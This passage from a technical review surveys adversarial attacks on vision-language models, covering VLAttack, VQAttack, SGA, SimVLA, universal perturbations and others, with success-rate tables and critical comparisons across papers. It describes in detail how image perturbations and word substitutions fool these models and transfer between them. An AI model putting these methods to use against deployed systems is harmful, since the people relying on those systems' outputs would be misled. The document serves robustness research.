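The last stage, the iterative cross-search attack, alters image and text together. VLAttack has 40 image steps in total, and the first stage has used 20. The last stage sorts the candidate texts from most to least similar to the original and divides the remaining 20 steps equally among them. If there are more than 20 candidates, it drops the least similar ones.

With *K* candidates left, each gets 20/*K* steps, rounded down. Five candidates get four steps each. Fifty candidates are cut to twenty, which get one step each. Rounding down can leave steps unused. For example, twelve candidates get one step each, which leaves eight unused.

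For each candidate text, VLAttack does the following:

1. It sends the victim the current altered image together with the candidate text.
2. If the answer is still right, it runs the allotted image steps on the public model, with the candidate text in the loss.
3. It queries the victim again with the new image and the same text.

The next candidate starts from the image the previous one produced, so the image changes build up. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the question is about a table's material. The first candidate is "What material is the table make of?" and the second is "What materials is the table made of?" Each gets six image steps, the number the rule gives for three candidates. If the text stage produces no candidates, the remaining 20 steps change only the image.

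Co-Attack also changes the text before the image, but it chooses a single new text without using the victim model's answers.

### Results on five models

Yin and colleagues attacked ViLT, BLIP, UniTAB, OFA and CLIP on six tasks: question answering, visual reasoning, visual entailment, referring expressions, captioning and image classification. They used only fine-tuned models that anyone can download, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. For each dataset, they drew 5,000 examples that the target model got right before the attack.

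The table gives success rates for most of the tasks that combine images and text. The older image attacks DR, SSP and FDA also distort a model's internal features, and the table shows whichever of them did best. The budget was 16/255, or 4/255 for referring expressions.

| Victim and task | Best older image attack | VLAttack's image stage alone | BERT-ATTACK alone | Co-Attack | Full VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
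| ViLT, question answering | 50.36% | 65.20% | 17.24% | 35.13% | 78.05% |
| ViLT, visual reasoning | 35.13% | 52.17% | 32.18% | 42.04% | 66.65% |
| BLIP, question answering | 11.84% | 25.04% | 21.04% | 14.24% | 48.78% |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 10.22% | 27.16% | 33.08% | 8.70% | 52.66% |
| UniTAB, question answering | 41.80% | 48.40% | 14.20% | 33.87% | 62.20% |
| UniTAB, referring expressions (RefCOCO) | 75.24% | 89.70% | 13.68% | 56.48% | 93.52% |
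| OFA, question answering | 40.02% | 54.05% | 10.22% | 51.16% | 78.82% |
| OFA, visual entailment | 20.90% | 29.19% | 10.51% | 18.66% | 41.78% |
| OFA, referring expressions (RefCOCO) | 27.06% | 40.82% | 13.15% | 32.04% | 56.62% |

The image stage outperformed the older image attacks on every task. The comparison is fair because all of them change only the image and none uses information from the victim model.

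The comparison between full VLAttack and the others is less even, because VLAttack gets many attempts and only has to succeed once. If an attacker ran the image stage and BERT-ATTACK separately on ViLT's questions, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed on about 71 per cent of questions. VLAttack's 78 per cent is only about seven points higher. On BLIP's visual reasoning task, the same calculation gives 51 per cent, and VLAttack reached 53. Against OFA on question answering, it gives 59 per cent and VLAttack reached 79, so the cross-search probably contributed a lot there.

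The ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method one at a time, support the same conclusion. On OFA and UniTAB, adding the text stage to the image stage raised the success rate. Querying the victim model with the finished altered image and each candidate text raised it again. The full method, which updates the image for each text, gave the best results. Attacking both encoders generally worked better than attacking either alone. On ViLT's visual reasoning task, attacking only the image encoder had very little effect, which makes sense because that encoder is a single linear layer.

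The models differed widely in how easily they were fooled. UniTAB and OFA have nearly the same structure and, according to Yin and colleagues, differ mainly in how they were trained. Yet on referring expressions VLAttack succeeded against UniTAB 94 per cent of the time and against OFA 57 per cent. BLIP resisted image changes much better than ViLT did. On visual reasoning, replacing one word fooled BLIP more often than the image stage did.

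VLAttack can reach higher success rates than those reported. Against ViLT on question answering, the success rate peaked when the first image stage took five of the 40 steps, and fell steadily as that stage grew longer. But with a shorter first stage, more of the successful examples have altered text, so Yin and colleagues chose 20 steps to keep the examples more natural. Doubling the total steps to 80 did not help.

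The VLAttack paper also replaced plain PGD with two variants that usually help attacks transfer between unrelated image models. One adds momentum to the steps, and the other randomly transforms the image at each step. On ViLT's questions, their success rates were 78.77 and 78.07 per cent, almost the same as before. On UniTAB's questions, the random transformations lowered the image stage's success rate from 48.40 to 42.74 per cent. The public model may already be so similar to the victim that these methods help little.

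### Captions and classification

For captioning and classification the prompt is fixed, so Yin and colleagues used only the image stage. These are pure transfer results.

VLAttack reduced OFA's CIDEr score for captions on MSCOCO from 145.43 to 2.16. The best older attack, SSP, reduced it to 23.54. In one example, OFA described a picture of a horse as a person. Some captions were broken sentences containing replacement characters, the symbols software shows when it cannot decode text. A score near 2 can therefore mean either a fluent description of the wrong thing or hardly any description at all. On ImageNet classification, VLAttack succeeded against OFA on 41.35 per cent of images, compared with 19.44 per cent for SSP.

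The results for CLIP were less consistent. Yin and colleagues added a linear classifier to CLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned it to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. When the encoder was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the attack succeeded on 84.98 per cent of images, hardly more than SSP's 84.26. When it was a vision transformer, the attack succeeded on only 15.74 per cent, even though the attacker again had the public encoder from which the victim had been fine-tuned.

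### A check by human raters

Yin and colleagues also asked people whether ViLT's answers after an attack were wrong. They randomly sampled 650 question-answering examples and posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged each answer against the original image and question, and the majority view counted.

| Workers' judgement of the answer | After SSP | After VLAttack |
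|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 413 | 307 |
| Not sure | 58 | 56 |
| Definitely wrong | 179 | 287 |

The workers judged 44 per cent of the answers after VLAttack definitely wrong and 47 per cent definitely correct. The automatic success rate for the same model and dataset was 78 per cent. If the sample was typical, about 507 of the 650 attacks had counted as successes, and the workers did not confirm roughly 220 of those. SSP's success rate was lower by about the same proportion, at 28 per cent in the workers' ratings compared with 50 per cent in the automatic measure. The ratings support the claim that VLAttack is the stronger attack, but not the 78 per cent success rate.

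Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Yin and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring of each question's ten human answers as correct, so an attack that switched the model to another accepted answer would count as a success, even though a worker would call that answer correct.

The human figure may still be too high for attacks that changed the question. The workers saw the original question, but the model had answered the altered one, so workers could have rated a correct answer to the altered question "definitely wrong". Showing them both questions would have exposed such cases.

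### How black is the box?

Yin and colleagues call the victim a black box because the attacker does not have its weights. That fits the usual definition, but their attacker still has a great deal:

- The public model has most or all of the victim's structure. For encoder-decoder models such as OFA the two are identical, and for ViLT and BLIP only the output layer may differ.
- The attacker has the weights from which the victim's fine-tuning started.
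- The attacker knows the question and can change it.
- The victim answers queries after the image stage, throughout the text stage and throughout the cross-search.

The paper does not report how many queries this takes, but the algorithm sets an upper limit. With fifty candidate texts, VLAttack can query the victim once after the image stage, fifty times in the text stage and forty times in the cross-search, for a total of 91 queries per image, plus any that BERT-ATTACK needs to rank the words. Easy examples take far fewer because the attack stops at its first success.

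These conditions suit an attacker who uses the service directly and can try the same question repeatedly, but not one who puts an altered picture on a web page for others to ask about. The success rates for the image stage alone are a better guide to the second case, though they still assume the attacker knew the question when computing the image.

Yin and colleagues name the shared structure as a limitation, and left attacks between models with different structures to later work.

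### VQAttack: the same idea without queries

A few months later, most of the same group took up that question in *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which attacks question-answering models without querying them. They tested each attack on the fine-tuned version of the surrogate and on four other models, so the results show how much an attack's success depends on the target being fine-tuned from the surrogate.

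VQAttack starts each round with a feature loss like VLAttack's and then attacks the answer itself. The public model cannot answer questions yet, but it has learned to fill in hidden words. The attacker therefore has GPT-4 combine the question and its right answer into a statement. For example, "What colour is the bus?" and "red" might become "The colour of the bus is red". VQAttack hides the word "red" and changes the pixels so that the public model becomes less likely to recover it. If a question has several accepted answers, VQAttack does this for each, so the attacker has to know them in advance.

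In some rounds, VQAttack also changes the question. It shifts the embedding of each informative word according to the gradient of the loss, then looks for the substitute whose embedding is closest to the shifted one. Over 20 rounds, a question with three informative words gets this update every five rounds. VLAttack may replace only one word, but VQAttack may replace several if the sentence similarity stays above 0.95.

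The table gives success rates on VQAv2, measured on 6,000 questions that all the victim models had answered correctly. The image budget was again 16/255. VLMO-B and VLMO-L are a smaller and a larger version of the same model.

| Surrogate | Its own fine-tuned version | Average of the four other models | Easiest other model | Hardest other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.0% | 27.5% | ALBEF, 30.4% | VLMO-B, 25.7% |
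| ALBEF | 75.2% | 37.8% | TCL, 61.3% | ViLT, 21.6% |
| TCL | 76.5% | 39.5% | ALBEF, 58.4% | ViLT, 21.8% |
| VLMO-B | 75.0% | 35.3% | ALBEF, 48.1% | ViLT, 18.7% |
| VLMO-L | 61.6% | 29.3% | ALBEF, 37.5% | ViLT, 13.1% |

With every surrogate, the attack succeeded at least about twice as often against the surrogate's own fine-tuned version as it did on average against the other models. With ViLT, it succeeded nearly three times as often. This is the clearest evidence that VLAttack's results depend on having the victim's public version.

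ALBEF and TCL have the same structure but different pre-training. Attacks between them succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 77 per cent against each one's own fine-tuned version and far less against ViLT. Shared structure seems to explain much of the advantage, and shared starting weights some of the rest. But shared structure isn't always enough, since attacks between VLMO-B and VLMO-L, which differ in size, succeeded only 31 to 34 per cent of the time.

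VQAttack's success rate against ViLT was 79.0 per cent, slightly higher than VLAttack's 78.05, even though VQAttack made no queries. It also used a stricter criterion, counting an answer as a success only if it was outside the whole set of correct answers. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The VQAttack experiments used a different sample of questions and random image transformations for all the image attacks. SSP and Co-Attack also had higher success rates against ViLT in these experiments. SSP's was 61.4 per cent, compared with 50.4 in the VLAttack experiments, and Co-Attack's was 50.1, compared with 35.1. Together, the results suggest that an attacker with the public version can do well without queries, but they don't show how much queries add.

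VQAttack's experiments also suggest how an attacker could do without the victim's scores. To include BERT-ATTACK as a baseline, Yin and colleagues let it query a fine-tuned version of the surrogate, then sent the resulting texts to the victim. An attacker with labelled data for the task could do the same by fine-tuning a copy of the public model. The texts didn't transfer well, though, with success rates between 8 and 15 per cent on the surrogates' own fine-tuned versions.

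### HQA-VLAttack and the cost of queries

In *HQA-VLAttack*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that VLAttack's cross-search inevitably uses a great many queries. They call VLAttack one of the most advanced query-based attacks but say that the number of queries it needs severely limits its use in practice. They give no count and do not compare their own method with VLAttack. Their experiments therefore show how well an attack can do without queries, but not whether it does better than VLAttack.

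HQA-VLAttack is a pure transfer attack, designed mainly for image-text retrieval. Earlier transfer attacks lowered the similarity between an image and its own caption but, according to Liu and colleagues, also lowered the image's similarity to other captions as a side effect. If all the similarities fall together, the right caption can still rank first. HQA-VLAttack lowers the image's similarity to the right captions and raises its similarity to wrong ones.

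The attack begins with the text, collecting synonyms for each word from a set of word vectors adjusted to reflect meaning. BERT instead chooses words that fit the context, so it may suggest "hate" for "love". The attack then makes the single substitution that most reduces the caption's similarity to the image, as measured on the surrogate.

The image attack has two steps. One lowers the similarity between the features of the original and altered images at every layer, as VLAttack does, but gives more weight to layers whose class token is already similar to the final one. The other works on batches of 16 image-caption pairs. It moves the altered image away from its own captions and towards the captions of other images in the batch, with ten times as much weight on moving away.

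Liu and colleagues used a budget of 2/255, ten PGD steps and one replaced word, the same limits as the original Co-Attack experiments. The table gives success rates for finding the right caption on Flickr30K, counting only the top-ranked caption. DRA is an earlier transfer attack, from 2024.

| Surrogate → victim | BERT-ATTACK | Co-Attack | DRA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 12.6% | 15.2% | 49.7% | 73.0% |
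| ALBEF → CLIP (vision transformer) | 29.3% | 23.6% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) → CLIP (ResNet) | 30.4% | 32.5% | 45.5% | 74.1% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) → ALBEF | 9.6% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

HQA-VLAttack did best in every case, by 13 to 29 points. Some of the success against CLIP comes from changing the text. Replacing a single word with BERT-ATTACK fooled CLIP's vision transformer on 29 per cent of images, more than Co-Attack did by changing both inputs. The attack from CLIP on ALBEF was the hardest and succeeded on only a quarter of images.

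Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to VLAttack's situation. They computed altered images and texts for retrieval with ALBEF, then gave them to a version of ALBEF fine-tuned to locate objects from phrases. Its accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set fell from 58.46 to 46.48 per cent, a loss of about a fifth of its correct answers, whereas Co-Attack lowered it only to 54.26 per cent. Liu and colleagues' method also lowered BLIP's CIDEr score for captions from 133.3 to 104.6. Both of their drops are moderate. VLAttack did far more damage to UniTAB on RefCOCO+, with a success rate of 93.40 per cent, but it had twice the pixel budget and a surrogate chosen to match the victim, and it used the victim's answers as a guide.

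### One image against several tasks

VLAttack can attack models on many tasks, but Yin and colleagues evaluated it on each task separately. They did not test whether one altered image could fool a model on several tasks. This matters for unified models, which perform different tasks according to the user's instruction, because an attacker usually doesn't know which instruction will come with the image.

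Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark for this case, called CrossVLAD. It has 3,000 images from MSCOCO, and in each one the attacker must make the model mistake one object for another, such as a bicycle for a motorcycle. The model then performs four tasks on the same altered image:

- In captioning, the attack succeeds if the caption mentions the false object and does not mention the real one.
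- In object detection, the model must report the false object at the real one's position.
- In region categorisation, the model must give the false object as the name of what is in a marked box.
- In object localisation, the model must point to the real object when asked to find the false one.

The attack is targeted, and the main measure is the share of images that succeed on all four tasks.

The paper's own attack, CRAFT, changes the features of the image patches that cover the object, pulling them towards the text embedding of the false category and away from those of the other categories. The experiments allowed perturbations of up to 16/255 and 100 PGD steps. The last column of the table shows whichever other attack did best against each model.

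| Model | CRAFT, average over the four tasks | CRAFT, all four tasks | Best other attack, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 39.4% | 28.6% | 8.7% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 60.1% | 48.5% | 9.8% |
| Florence-2 | 70.7% | 47.1% | 26.4% |

Success rates for separate tasks can mislead. An attack aimed at Florence-2's captions succeeded on 93.5 per cent of them, but only 21.3 per cent of its images fooled the model on all four tasks. CRAFT succeeded on fewer captions, 76.5 per cent, but 47.1 per cent of its images fooled the model on all four tasks. If CRAFT's successes on the four tasks had been independent, that last figure would have been only about 24 per cent. The successes therefore tend to fall on the same images, as one would expect if the tasks rely on the same features.

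The choice of task matters nearly as much as the new method. An attack aimed only at region categorisation fooled Florence-2 on all four tasks for 42.0 per cent of images, compared with 47.1 per cent for CRAFT. Targeting the object itself also mattered, as CRAFT's rate fell to 15.0 per cent when it used the features of the whole image.

The figures for UnifiedIO-2 are slightly inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues report success on all four tasks for 48.5 per cent of images and on at least three for 65.2 per cent. These rates imply an average of at least 61.0 per cent per task, but they report 60.1. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with other attacks, none of which passed 10 per cent on all four tasks.

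CRAFT computes its gradients on the victim model, and all three models kept their original pre-trained weights. The benchmark therefore measures transfer between tasks within one model, under white-box conditions. It doesn't test whether one image could fool several tasks when the attacker has only the public weights, as in VLAttack. That would require computing images on the public weights and testing them on a fine-tuned copy.

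## Experiments that transfer attacks between different pre-trained models

An attacker who does not know which public model a victim is built on has to compute the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Researchers have mostly studied this case on image-text retrieval, using the same four models: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer and one with a ResNet. All the attacks are pure transfer attacks. Unless another dataset is named, the success rates below are for attacks on caption retrieval for Flickr30K images, where an attack succeeds if the right caption is no longer ranked first.

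### Several captions instead of one

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe *Set-level Guidance Attack* as the first study of this kind of transfer. They first asked why Co-Attack's images so often fail on a new model. A Flickr30K image has five captions, and Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one of them. On ALBEF, where they computed the attack, 80.6 per cent of the altered images no longer matched any of their captions. But on TCL, 50.5 per cent of those images matched one of the other captions again, because the attack had not moved them away from what the captions have in common.

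Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses all of an image's captions together, and five sizes of the image, from half to one and a half times the original. It has three stages:

1. For each caption *t*ᵢ, replace one word so that the new caption *t*ᵢ′ has the lowest possible cosine similarity to the original image *x*.
2. Change the pixels to minimise Σᵢ Σₛ cos( *E*ₜₑₓₜ(*t*ᵢ′), *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*′ resized to scale *s*) ). With five captions and five sizes, this is a sum of 25 similarities.
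3. Go back to the original caption and replace one word again, this time to minimise its similarity to the altered image *x*′.

The captions from stage 1 only guide the image attack. The victim receives the image from stage 2 and the caption from stage 3.

The table gives success rates for attacks computed on ALBEF, with a budget of 2/255, ten PGD steps and one replaced word.

| Attack | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP (vision transformer) | CLIP (ResNet) |
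|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, image only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK, one word only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Both, computed separately | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

SGA fooled ALBEF, the surrogate, almost every time, but it succeeded on fewer than half of the images with TCL, which has the same structure, and on about a third with CLIP. Co-Attack beat the separate attacks on ALBEF but did worse than them on all three other models, so an attack that is stronger on the surrogate can be weaker on other models. Using the whole set of captions seems to address the problem that Lu and colleagues found. With SGA, the share of successful images that matched another caption on TCL fell from 50.5 to 28.9 per cent.

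### How much one word does

As with HQA-VLAttack, much of SGA's success against CLIP comes from the text. Against CLIP's vision transformer, SGA's success rate was only four percentage points higher than that of replacing one word alone. It hardly mattered which model was used to choose the word, since words chosen using CLIP itself did no better (28.3 per cent).

This also affects how to read Lu and colleagues' observation that attacks transfer better from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP than in the other direction. SGA succeeded on 33.4 per cent of images from ALBEF to CLIP's vision transformer, and on 13.4 per cent from CLIP to ALBEF. But changing a word in the caption was enough by itself for 29.3 and 9.6 per cent respectively, so the rest of SGA added about four points in each direction. The difference seems to come mainly from how easily a changed word stops each target model from matching an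 image to its caption.

Some of these successes may not be mistakes by the model. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks of this kind limit the number of replaced words but not the meaning of the replacements.

### Later methods

SGA's successors kept the retrieval test and looked for ways to make the attack depend less on the surrogate. Each added a different idea:

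- Transferable Multimodal Attack (TMM, 2024) separates features that image and text share from those that they do not. According to Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, it destroys the shared features and adds more of the others.
- Diverse Region Attack (DRA, 2024) takes its gradients from varied images in the region that the attack passes through, instead of from the current image alone.
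- SA-AET (2025) samples from triangles whose corners are the original image, an earlier altered version and the current one. It also compares image and text in a smaller space, without the embedding dimensions that carry little meaning.
- GLEAM (2025) transforms both the whole image and small regions of it while computing the change.

SADCA, the attack in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), alternates between changing the text and changing the image. Each of its five rounds replaces a word and then takes ten steps on the image, so each change is based on the latest version of the other input. The attack also pulls the image towards 20 randomly chosen captions of other pictures while pushing it away from its own. Random captions worked better than the most similar or the least similar ones.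 At each step the attack computes its gradient on ten randomly cropped and transformed copies of the image.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much perturbations depend on the surrogate. They computed perturbations on images with almost no content, either random noise or the average of all the images in the dataset, and added them to real photographs. The perturbations fooled the surrogate, a CLIP model, and transferred fairly well to the other CLIP model but much less well to ALBEF and TCL. Since the average image shows nothing in particular, Yu and colleagues conclude that such perturbations mostly exploit biases specific to the surrogate.

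Their method, DeBias-Attack, subtracts this component. At each step it computes the ordinary gradient *g* and a reference gradient *r*, which comes from a perturbation trained on the average image plus fresh noise. The corrected direction is

*d* = *g* − β · max(*g*·*r*, 0) / |*r*|² · *r*

Setting β = 1 would remove the entire component of *g* along *r*. Yu and colleagues use β = 0.9, and they leave *g* unchanged when the two gradients point in opposing directions.

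The next table shows success rates at 8/255. The first six rows are from Yu and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues. The two groups' rates for SGA, DRA and SA-AET agree to within a point on these pairs of models.

| Attack | ALBEF → TCL | ALBEF → CLIP (vision transformer) | CLIP (vision transformer) → ALBEF | CLIP (vision transformer) → CLIP (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 39.9% | 30.0% | 8.9% | 29.7% |
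| SGA | 87.4% | 37.1% | 22.8% | 53.7% |
| DRA | 91.9% | 46.7% | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| SA-AET | 96.2% | 55.8% | 36.4% | 71.3% |
| GLEAM | 96.3% | 66.9% | 51.8% | 79.3% |
| DeBias-Attack | 97.7% | 70.1% | 61.5% | 83.0% |
| SA-AET, 50 steps and image transformations | 99.6% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 94.8% |
| SADCA | 98.5% | 81.1% | 87.1% | 97.9% |

The gains are large, especially from CLIP to ALBEF, where the rate rose from 9 to 87 per cent. Yu and colleagues also list TMM, but its rates from ALBEF are identical to those in an early version of Fang and colleagues' paper, which used a budget of 12/255, so those rates may not belong in a comparison at 8/255.

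The row for SA-AET with 50 steps is the most useful for judging the new ideas. SADCA takes 50 image steps and SA-AET normally takes ten, so Li and colleagues also ran SA-AET with 50 steps and added SIA, an existing transformation method from image classification. These changes raised SA-AET's rate from CLIP to ALBEF by 42 points. SADCA's own design added another eight points, but from ALBEF to TCL SADCA did slightly worse than the upgraded SA-AET. Most of SADCA's lead over the published SA-AET therefore comes from the extra steps and SIA. DeBias-Attack took only eight steps, so its lower rates don't show that its idea is worse.

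Lu and colleagues had also tried borrowing techniques from image classification, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Adding momentum or random resizing to the separate attacks mostly lowered their transfer rates, and Co-Attack gained at most ten points. However, they used older techniques, a perturbation limit of 2/255 and ten steps, which may be enough to explain the difference.

### SimVLA: a simpler attack

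Ren and colleagues instead examined which parts of the three-stage design an attacker needs. They found a fault in each stage, and their attack, SimVLA, corrects all three faults.

In stage 1, SGA and its successors use BERT-ATTACK's masking step to find the word that changes the caption's embedding most when masked. This step ignores the image, although the attack aims to separate the caption from the image. SimVLA also masks the words, but it compares each masked caption with the image and replaces the word whose absence moves the caption furthest from the image. To make the choice less dependent on one exact image, it averages the embeddings of four noisy copies of the image.

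In stage 2, the altered captions guide the image attack, but they may mention things the image does not show. Ren and colleagues give the example of a dog playing with a ball "under the guidance of owner", where the owner is barely visible, if at all. Pushing the image away from "owner" wastes some of the small pixel changes the attack is allowed. SimVLA therefore ranks the words again and drops the least relevant one from the caption that guides the image attack.

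Stage 3 makes the attack transfer less well because replacing a word a second time, against the altered image, fits the attack more closely to the surrogate. Ren and colleagues tested this on SGA. Adding stage 3 lowered the average similarity between altered images and captions on ALBEF from −0.083 to −0.093, so the attack was stronger by its own measure. But the share of images on which it fooled CLIP's vision transformer fell from 35.7 to 32.4 per cent. SimVLA leaves the stage out.

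For the image steps, SimVLA uses an existing optimiser that searches for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image have little effect on the loss. Success rates at 2/255 with one replaced word were as follows.

| Attack | ALBEF → TCL | ALBEF → CLIP (vision transformer) | CLIP (vision transformer) → ALBEF | CLIP (vision transformer) → CLIP (ResNet) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
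| SGA | 45.8% | 32.4% | 12.4% | 38.4% | 3,213 s |
| DRA | 48.2% | 36.7% | 13.2% | 44.2% | 6,238 s |
| SA-AET | 54.7% | 37.8% | 13.9% | 45.9% | 8,040 s |
| SimVLA | 63.7% | 52.5% | 22.0% | 55.6% | 2,873 s |

SimVLA beat SA-AET by 8.01 to 14.71 points across all twelve pairs of different models, using about 36 per cent of the time and 46 per cent of the peak memory. The time ratio is approximate because SA-AET ran on a different graphics card. DRA and SGA ran on the same card as SimVLA, which took 46 per cent of DRA's time and 89 per cent of SGA's. Deleting stage 3 shortened the older attacks by only 4 to 6 per cent, so most of the time saved must come from the simpler losses.

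The rates are lower under a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the right caption out of the top ten. By this criterion, attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's vision transformer succeeded on 17.6 per cent of images with SimVLA and 11.0 per cent with SA-AET.

### Was the added complexity worth it?

Ren and colleagues conclude that complicated losses and repeated stages bring little and may even do harm. Their results support this for small pixel budgets. At 2/255, DRA and SA-AET's additions to SGA raised its success rate by about five points when attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's vision transformer, but took two and a half times as long to compute. When Ren and colleagues made SimVLA choose the word from the text alone, as older attacks do, instead of also using the image, its success rate fell from 52.5 to 41.6 per cent. Restoring stage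 3 lowered the rate by seven points, and keeping the irrelevant word lowered it by one.

The three corrections together explain less against TCL, however. The borrowed optimiser contributed most, at four points, while the choice of word contributed three points and the other two corrections one or less.

Deleting stage 3 doesn't help every attack either. It clearly helped SGA, but with DRA and SA-AET some results improved and others got worse. Ren and colleagues write that all three gained on average, yet the mean of the twelve rates they report for SA-AET fell slightly, from 37.2 to 36.9 per cent. These results suggest that an attacker can drop the stage without losing much.

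SimVLA's lead also shrinks as the pixel budget grows. When attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's vision transformer, it led SA-AET by 14.7 points at 2/255, 8.1 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 16/255. This would make sense if much of the lead comes from a better choice of word, since the image attack contributes more at larger budgets. From ALBEF to TCL at 8/255, SimVLA reached 82.8 per cent, while both Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured about 96 for SA-AET. Comparisons across papers are rough (their rates for SGA on CLIP at this budget differ by about six points), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points. The elaborate image methods do seem to help when the attacker may change the image more.

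Even at 2/255, SimVLA was probably not the strongest attack available. Ren and colleagues did not compare it with HQA-VLAttack, whose rates under the same limits were nine points higher from ALBEF to TCL and over 18 points higher from CLIP's vision transformer to its ResNet. The set-ups look comparable, since Liu and colleagues' rates for DRA were within three points of Ren and colleagues'. HQA-VLAttack's single text change fits the case against stage 3, but its pull towards wrong captions fits less well, because Ren and colleagues had tried similar losses and found that they mainly helped on the surrogate. The details of such a loss evidently matter, and the evidence does not show that attackers should avoid losses of this kind.

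Replacing a second word in the caption helps more than most of these refinements. When SimVLA's attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's vision transformer, it raised the success rate from 52.5 to 69.3 per cent. Increasing the pixel budget eightfold instead raised the rate to 72.2 per cent. Replacing five words raised it to 93.9 per cent, but may leave little of the original caption.

Ren and colleagues also gave the altered pairs to open large vision-language models and asked whether image and text matched. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was "no" for 70.6 per cent of SimVLA's pairs and 66.6 per cent of SGA's, but for only about 51 per cent of DRA's and SA-AET's. This result favours the simpler attacks, but Li and colleagues ran a similar test at 8/255 and found SA-AET ahead of SGA, by 48.2 to 36.0 per cent. Attacks that replace an important word also have an advantage in this kind of test,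 because "no match" may then be the correct answer.

### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image in advance and run the surrogate on it many times. A universal perturbation removes both requirements because it is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any image. The attacker still needs a surrogate and some other images to train the pattern on, but computes it only once.

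ETU, the attack from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024), makes a universal pattern for images only. It mixes each training image with itself and with others to make the training data more varied. Fang and colleagues add a universal word, so that the same pattern and word can be used for every image-text pair. In their examples, "luckily" or "getting" replaces a word in each sentence.

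Fang and colleagues don't optimise the pattern directly but train a generator, a small network that turns a fixed piece of random noise into a perturbation. For each training image, the generator produces a perturbation δ, and its main loss is

log( *S*ₒwₙ / (*S*ₒwₙ + *S*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) )

where *S*ₒwₙ adds up exp(cos/τ) for the altered image and its own captions, and *S*ₒₜₕₑᵣ does the same for captions of an unrelated image. The constant τ is 0.1. Minimising the loss pushes the image away from its own captions and towards the others. This reverses the training that taught the model to match images and texts in the first place. For the unrelated captions, the method picks from a random batch the set whose embeddings are furthest from the image. Another loss moves the altered image's embedding away from the original's. A second generator produces the word in the same way.

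Training used 30,000 captioned images. The table shows the results *One Perturbation is Enough* reports for a pattern and word made on ALBEF. X-VLM is another fused model.

| Victim | Trained on Flickr30K | Trained on MSCOCO instead | Trained on Flickr30K, victim's images smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90.1% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| TCL | 62.1% | 58.9% | 32.4% |
| CLIP (ResNet) | 54.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
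| BLIP | 44.8% | 35.0% | 29.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 43.1% | 39.8% | 42.5% |
| X-VLM | 20.5% | 17.6% | 19.3% |

Training on a different dataset from the one under attack weakened the attack by two to ten points. An attacker therefore doesn't need images from the victim's dataset, though both datasets contain everyday photographs, and a larger difference between datasets might weaken the attack more.

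The last column again shows how much a single word contributes to the attack. Gaussian smoothing weakens the pattern by blurring the image slightly, but does not change the word. It more than halved the success rate on ALBEF and nearly halved it on TCL, but had almost no effect on CLIP's vision transformer, where the word probably does most of the damage. A stronger cleaning method, which uses a diffusion model to remove the perturbation, raised the success rate on X-VLM from 20.5 to 66.1 per cent, apparently because it also removed details that the models need.

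The universal word saves the attacker less work than the universal pattern, because the attacker still has to run the masking step on the surrogate for each new sentence to find which word to replace. An attacker who can alter only images and never sees the text can't use the universal word.

An early version of Fang and colleagues' paper compared the universal attack with attacks computed for each image and found that the universal attack had a higher average success rate. From ALBEF to TCL, it succeeded on 66.7 per cent of images, compared with 44.0 per cent for SGA, a per-image attack. But the universal attack had a budget of 12/255, and SGA's rate is close to what Lu and colleagues measured at 2/255. At 8/255, Li and colleagues measured 87.9 per cent for SGA on the same pair of models. At equal budgets, then, a universal perturbation probably succeeds much less often than one tailored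 to each image.

The comparison with ETU is also uneven because ETU does not change the text. On MSCOCO, the universal pattern and word from ALBEF fooled TCL on 82.5 per cent of images, while ETU fooled it on 27.4 per cent. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on that dataset, using BERT-ATTACK to replace one word was enough to fool TCL on 35.9 per cent.

Universal attacks may also need far less data than Fang and colleagues used. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes universal patterns made from 1,000 images and their captions. These patterns transferred between MSCOCO and Flickr30K and between models. The paper also describes universal patches, made from equally small sets, that cover part of an image and leave the rest unchanged.

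## The NeurIPS 2023 evaluation of large vision-language models

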